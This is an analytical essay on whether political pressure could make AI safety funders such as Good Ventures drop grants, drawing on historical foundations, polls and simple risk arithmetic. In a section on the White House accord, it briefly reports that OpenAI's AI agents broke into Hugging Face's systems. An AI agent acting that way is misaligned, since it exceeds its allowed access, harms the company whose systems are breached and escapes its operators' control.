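| July 21 | Lance Gooden and five other House members | A Justice Department investigation | Singham's network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation |
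| September 10 | House Science Committee | Records on foreign funding | Indivisible, the Sierra Club, 350.org and Oil Change International |
| September 23 | Jason Smith and John Moolenaar | An IRS investigation | Nonprofits with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party |

The request by Smith and Moolenaar, reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026), matters most for its tax implications. Smith had already asked the Treasury to revoke such groups' tax exemptions. A Treasury spokesperson responded that tax-exempt status "is not a shield for foreign influence", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*.

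The suspicion of China has some basis. OpenAI reported in June that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. But Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center near them, and foreign money is a poor explanation for an opinion that common. Even some supporters of building the data centers agree. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by NOTUS, called pretending that the anxiety is fake "the surest path to failure".

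This accusation fits AI safety funders badly. Many of their grantees want tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Representative Gooden's office (2026) complains in its letter that Chinese and Russian state media oppose such limits. Of the letters, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, comes closest to AI safety. Cotton objected that Sanders's panel on "the existential threat of AI" had included two people he called Chinese government affiliates, one of them a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Scientists who worry about catastrophic risk often talk to Chinese colleagues, because an agreement without China would achieve little. A committee that wanted to investigate a safety funder could start with a grant for a meeting between such scientists.

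### The accord with AI companies and public opinion

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on September 29, two weeks after he called the danger a hoax. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027.

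The accord makes it harder for officials to say that AI safety is just an ideology. It may also create work for groups that AI safety funders helped build. OpenAI had already brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the accord binds only the companies, and a White House that trusts them to hire their own auditors may see less need for independently funded critics.

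Voters are much more worried than the president. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and she writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began their campaign. The campaign may not have caused the increase, since the industry's own warnings were in the news at the same time.

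Some Republicans in Congress have acted on the same worries. On September 10, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was leading a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Senators of both parties sent the company questions, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that, two days after Trump's remark to Huang, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

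A Republican led the only Senate investigation that came out of that month's alarm, and its target was an AI company. This gives safety funders potential allies that the Ford Foundation lacked in the House in 1969. It is uncertain how much they would help. Most voters have probably never heard of Coefficient Giving, and a senator can demand audits of OpenAI and still attack the billionaire who paid to develop such audits.

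## Whether AI safety funders could retreat in the same way

The prediction that government hostility will cost AI safety work its funding depends on four premises:

1. Officials' hostility will become official action, such as a subpoena, an audit or a criminal investigation.
2. That action, or the threat of it, will raise the funders' costs.
3. The funders will respond by dropping contested grants.
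4. Other donors will not replace the money.

The whole argument can be doubtful even when each premise looks likely. If, for illustration, each of the four premises had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 24 percent of the time. But the argument can survive without the first premise if the threat is believable enough. Ford, for example, rewrote its grant agreements in 2003 even though the Senate never held a hearing.

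### Will hostility become official action?

Officials need a legal reason to examine a funder, and they could easily find one for AI safety funders. Some of the field's money goes to foreign research groups and to meetings with Chinese scientists, which could support a charge of foreign influence. Forlini also reports that some effective altruists have advocated open borders, which the Bondi memo lists as a suspect agenda. The memo should not apply to a peaceful movement, but an agent searching files for those agendas might still come across this one.

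Critics have also published material that a committee could use. The June letter about data centers relied on reports by two advocacy groups. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a Stanford student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown, using political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Partisanship gives officials another motive, since a Republican with no opinion about AI might still want to investigate a large Democratic donor. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) called Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor and reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI.

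The change in control of the House makes action by Congress less likely. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) predicted that Democrats would focus on companies' dealings with the Trump administration if they won a chamber. Some on the left also dislike effective altruism, but investigating it would be a strange use of a new committee chair's limited time while most voters are worried about AI. The Trump administration can still act until its term ends in January 2029.

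An AI safety funder or one of its grantees could quite plausibly receive a demand for documents before then. A large funder is much less likely to lose its tax exemption. The administration has been attacking the Soros network for far longer and has not publicly revoked an exemption there.

### What action would cost the funders

Legal bills would be a small part of the burden of an investigation for the largest funder. In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. If a congressional investigation cost Good Ventures an assumed $2 million, that would be about a third of 1 percent of that year's grants.

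In the comments on Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources "more finite than capital". An investigation would draw on all of them.

The same investigation would be much harder on grantees. The House Ways and Means Committee is tracing $39 million that it says went from Neville Roy Singham to the three groups it subpoenaed in July. Its chairman complained that his earlier requests had not produced "a single responsive document" (King, 2026, *House panel subpoenas three far-left nonprofits*). Two of the groups are fighting the subpoenas on First Amendment grounds (Dorgan, 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas*). A small AI policy group would need outside lawyers to fight a subpoena, and its funder would probably have to pay for them.

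A threat can impose some of these burdens even if the government never acts on it. Kuttner doubts that the Treasury's reported plan will succeed in removing exemptions but thinks it could well intimidate big foundations. This premise needs the least argument of the four, since every past investigation in the record took up money and staff time.

### How these funders compare with Rockefeller and Ford

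It is harder to judge whether higher costs would make the funders drop grants. In a May 2026 survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, more than half of the foundation chief executives cited risk aversion as a barrier. But most large foundations have boards and broad programs, and AI safety funders differ from them in several ways. The Rockefeller Foundation's withdrawal of funding from Kinsey and Ford's record in the 1970s are more useful comparisons because the reasons for those decisions are better documented.

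| | Rockefeller, 1954 | Ford, 1970s | Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Trustees, after the founder's death | Trustees, including Henry Ford II until 1976 | Two living donors, with advice from Coefficient's staff |
| Outside businesses | Companies linked to the family's name | Ford cars, which opponents threatened to boycott | Technology companies that Moskovitz co-founded or invested in |
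| Legal form | Private foundation | Private foundation under the 1969 rules | Private foundation, LLC and related 501(c)(4) organization |
| Commitment to the contested work | Weak for Kinsey by 1954 | Strong for civil rights under Bundy | Strong for AI safety, weaker for its unusual branches |
| Safer uses for the money | Many | Many | Many, including malaria control |
| Response to pressure | Ended the grants, partly for other reasons | Kept funding civil rights | No public sign of retreat so far |

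Moskovitz and Tuna can accept a risk without first persuading a cautious board. Trustees of a permanent foundation may turn down a risky grant to protect the institution's future. Moskovitz and Tuna have less reason to do so because they want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

Living donors also have weaknesses. Critics attack them by name, and they cannot rotate off the board when they are tired. If Moskovitz changed his mind about AI policy work, his decision could affect more than half of the field's philanthropic money, which is more power than any single Ford trustee had over civil rights funding.

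The donors' business interests probably make them more cautious, because a government that wants to hurt a technology investor can use regulators, federal contracts and merger reviews as well as the IRS. Moskovitz, for example, co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He has given his Anthropic shares to charity, so a fall in their price would no longer cost him money personally, but it would leave less for grants.

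Moskovitz and Tuna have an option that Ford's trustees lacked, because the trustees controlled only money already inside a private foundation. The two donors could fund a contested project with their own money, through an LLC or a 501(c)(4) organization, and give up the tax deduction. Neither form would protect them from a subpoena, and money already in Good Ventures has to stay under the foundation rules.

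Good Ventures also has plenty of other work to fund. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put Good Ventures' spending on international development at $203.4 million in 2024. It could move money from AI policy to malaria nets and still do much good by its own standards, much as Rockefeller could move from sex research to wheat. A charity such as the Future of Life Institute has fewer uncontroversial programs to fall back on, so it would probably resist pressure to retreat for longer.

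### The Good Ventures withdrawal of 2024

The donors' behavior under criticism is better evidence than their legal form. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking, or at most about $29 million based on the 2023 total, and less than 10 percent of any one program. It said that working in so many fields had "stretched us too thin", and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and said the cuts did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

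Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. People in the field identified several, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed shrimp and insects, and research into whether AI systems could deserve moral concern (known as "digital minds" research).

In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said the cuts fell on areas that combined "low conviction" with "highest pain potential". He worried that work on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios", in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on humanity. He also doubted that using an intermediary would protect a donor. Good Ventures gave a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city blamed Good Ventures for supporting him.

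Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, gave reputation more weight as an explanation than Moskovitz did. Lightcone operates LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. In a podcast summarized in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka is not neutral, because the new policy apparently made Lightcone ineligible. Moskovitz called "PR risk" too narrow an explanation. He said he also felt responsible for what his money paid for and did not want to discover that he had financed a platform for someone he loathed.

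The two men disagree about how much reputation mattered, but Moskovitz's comments show that it mattered to some degree. A donor who stops funding insect welfare partly because defending it is tiring might also stop funding an AI project that attracts a subpoena.

Still, the withdrawal was not a case of government pressure, so it fails the test for a chilling effect. Nothing on record suggests that any official had objected to shrimp welfare or digital minds. Moskovitz said the attacks he had in mind came from effective altruists who wanted to argue about every decision. The Biden administration, then in office, had drawn on an Open Philanthropy grantee's work for its order on AI.

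Moskovitz mentioned fear of retaliation once, giving "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of the stress that came with work he believed in. He did not list that work among the things he was giving up. He did not say who might retaliate, but it was an election year and he may well have had a future administration in mind. This is only one remark, made before any threat had materialized, but it suggests that he tolerates political risk better when he is convinced of the cause.

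He is convinced that AI safety matters, and in the same discussion he said it deserved more of the foundation's attention than other causes at that time. The 2024 decision therefore makes a general retreat look unlikely and a selective one fairly likely. Under pressure, Good Ventures would probably keep its main technical grantees and drop small projects that its donors already found awkward.

Some of the 2024 decisions did not last. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy projects. Funding conservative policy groups makes sense when Republicans hold power, but it could also be an attempt to win favor, and no public evidence shows which motive was stronger.

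### Whether other donors would replace the money

Other donors replaced only part of what Good Ventures had stopped giving, even though they had no government campaign to fear. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to support insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities, a research group, through 2026. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding* wrote that the group's other invertebrate and wild animal projects still had no secure funding, and that replacement money for research on digital sentience came without long-term commitments.

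A larger gap opened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Open Philanthropy wrote that this left "a sizable funding gap" in AI risk and pandemic prevention. It was the most obvious replacement donor, but its own available assets had fallen by half in the same period before recovering half of the loss.

Donations from employees of AI companies could make the next funding gap easier to fill. Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared in Stan to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. This is a projection, and employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait months before they can sell their shares. But if only 1 percent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about eight times Open Philanthropy's estimated AI safety grants in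 2023.

Unusually, the company that made many of these donors rich, Anthropic, is itself a political target. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort by the president's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". If the government damaged Anthropic's business, the share price would fall and employees would have less to give. An official campaign could therefore frighten Good Ventures and also shrink the donations that might replace its grants.

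Their gifts would also give critics an easy argument. Crozier has already attacked groups that warn about AI for taking money from Anthropic's allies. A newsroom that covers AI companies might reasonably refuse money from Anthropic employees, even if no official had objected.

These donors could add to the risk by giving through donor-advised funds. Many newly rich people put shares into such funds, whose sponsors have the final say over each grant. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, found that Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and Schwab's DAFgiving360 all blocked gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center after its indictment. No court had convicted the center, and the IRS had not revoked its tax exemption. The sponsors kept allowing gifts to some other institutions in serious legal trouble and would not fully explain the difference.

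Sponsors of this kind controlled more than $327 billion in 2024 and handled about a quarter of individual giving. An indictment of one AI safety group could therefore block gifts from hundreds of donors who were not afraid. Those donors could still give other money, but they could not take back what they had already put into the fund.

A few hundred individual donors, however, are much harder to intimidate than one foundation, because officials would have to find them first and most would never receive a letter. The fourth premise probably holds for the first year of a sudden retreat but is much weaker over several years, especially for research that Anthropic's employees already understand and value.

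Much would depend on whether the new donors made their own decisions, because donors who follow the same adviser add money to the field but not much independent judgment. Coefficient Giving wants to advise more donors. Habryka argued in the 2024 discussion that its staff would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind even when recommending grants to other donors. Moskovitz replied that more donors would make the organization more independent of him, and he offered to leave its board.

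### Which grants are most exposed

Exposure depends on what tax law allows and on how easily a critic can describe a grant as political. This ranking runs from the least to the most exposed type.

| Grant type | May a private foundation pay for it? | Likely accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical research | Yes | It serves a "doomer" ideology |
| 2. Evaluation of AI models | Yes | The evaluators' donors own shares in AI companies |
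| 3. Policy research | Yes, if it is nonpartisan analysis | Donors are buying influence over officials |
| 4. Journalism | Yes | Donors are buying alarming coverage |
| 5. Lobbying | No, without a penalty tax | A billionaire is writing the law |

Technical research is the safest work to fund because it produces papers and software, much of which AI companies use. Evaluation is riskier, since a bad result can embarrass a powerful company, but it has more protection than it did a year ago because the White House accord calls for outside auditors. An official who accepted that commitment would find it awkward to attack the people who know how to do the audits.

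Policy research comes third because the people who write it talk to legislators. Journalism could swap places with it. The First Amendment strongly protects reporters from the government, but it does not require a foundation to renew a grant, and small news organizations were among the best-documented losers in 2026.

Grants for lobbying are the easiest to attack, but donors would not necessarily drop them first. This money comes through an LLC or a 501(c)(4) organization, from donors who have already chosen to enter a political fight. A donor may be quicker to stop funding a policy report that they find only mildly interesting.

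The topic can also matter more than the type of grant. Research on digital minds is technical or philosophical, yet Good Ventures dropped it while continuing to fund policy work. A scientific meeting with Chinese researchers might be more likely to draw a subpoena than a lobbying campaign in Sacramento.

### An example with one funder and with six

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic simple. A research group gets its whole budget of $3 million a year from one funder. The funder has a 20 percent chance of leaving within the year, and other donors would replace 30 percent of any money lost. The expected loss is:

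$3,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.70 = $420,000

If six funders give $500,000 each, and each has the same 20 percent chance of leaving, the expected loss is still $420,000. But if they decide independently, the chance that the group loses all its original funding falls from 20 percent with one funder to about 0.006 percent with six (0.20 to the sixth power), or roughly 1 in 16,000.

A government campaign breaks the independence, because all six funders read the same news and may call the same lawyers. Suppose a campaign has a 20 percent chance of occurring. If it does, each funder leaves with a probability of 80 percent, and if it does not, with a probability of 5 percent. Each funder's overall chance of leaving is unchanged:

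(0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20

But the chance that all six leave rises to about 5.2 percent, around 800 times higher than before. The chance that at least four leave rises from 1.7 percent to 18 percent.

| | One funder | Six independent funders | Six funders facing one campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $420,000 | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Chance that every funder leaves | 20% | 0.006% | 5.2% |

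Even in the last column, six funders are much better than one. But that column probably understates the expected loss, because a campaign would also scare away some of the replacement donors. If those donors replaced only 10 percent of the lost money during a campaign and 30 percent at other times, the expected loss would rise to $516,000. Adding more funders of the same kind would not reduce that loss.

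### What funders and grantees can do to prepare

Having several funders protects a group most when they would leave for different reasons. Six people who got rich at Anthropic and take advice from Coefficient may behave almost like one funder. A better mix might include a conservative family foundation, a cryptocurrency donor and several hundred small givers. Conservative donors would be especially valuable now, because they would make it harder for officials to call the group a front for Democrats. However, a staff of ten may not have time to write reports for six foundations.

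Savings help a grantee withstand a loss of funding, whatever its cause. If the group in the example had saved $1.5 million, lost all six funders in a campaign and replaced 10 percent of their money, it would have $1.8 million. That would pay for about seven months at its old size, or longer if it cut costs. Grantees can rarely save from a grant tied to one project, so a funder that wants them to survive its departure should give general support. A final grant that pays for another year would also help.

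A group can prepare legally by recording its lobbying hours, keeping its grant agreements in order and choosing a lawyer before any letter from investigators arrives. This makes an investigation cheaper and reduces the chance that investigators will find a real violation, but it won't reassure a funder who is afraid of publicity. Funders could split the cost of keeping one law firm available to all their grantees.

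Openly listing donors and conflicts of interest weakens the charge of secrecy, which is often the most damaging part of an exposé, but it also helps critics trace the funding network. Moskovitz declined in 2024 to explain particular decisions because more information would give people more to attack. But Good Ventures can hardly keep its grants secret, because its tax return lists them. If it also publishes its reasons, readers can judge a grant on more than a critic's diagram of that network.

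A foreign foundation has no American tax exemption to lose, and its trustees may care little about a hearing in Washington. But its American grantees could be accused of foreign influence, the charge Republicans have pressed hardest. The subpoenas to the Singham groups cited "significant concerns regarding foreign influence over a tax-exempt organization", as King reported. Foreign money therefore protects work done abroad better than work done in the United States. A British or Canadian laboratory with local funding could keep studying AI safety during an American campaign, while a policy group in Washington that took the same money might become a target because of it.
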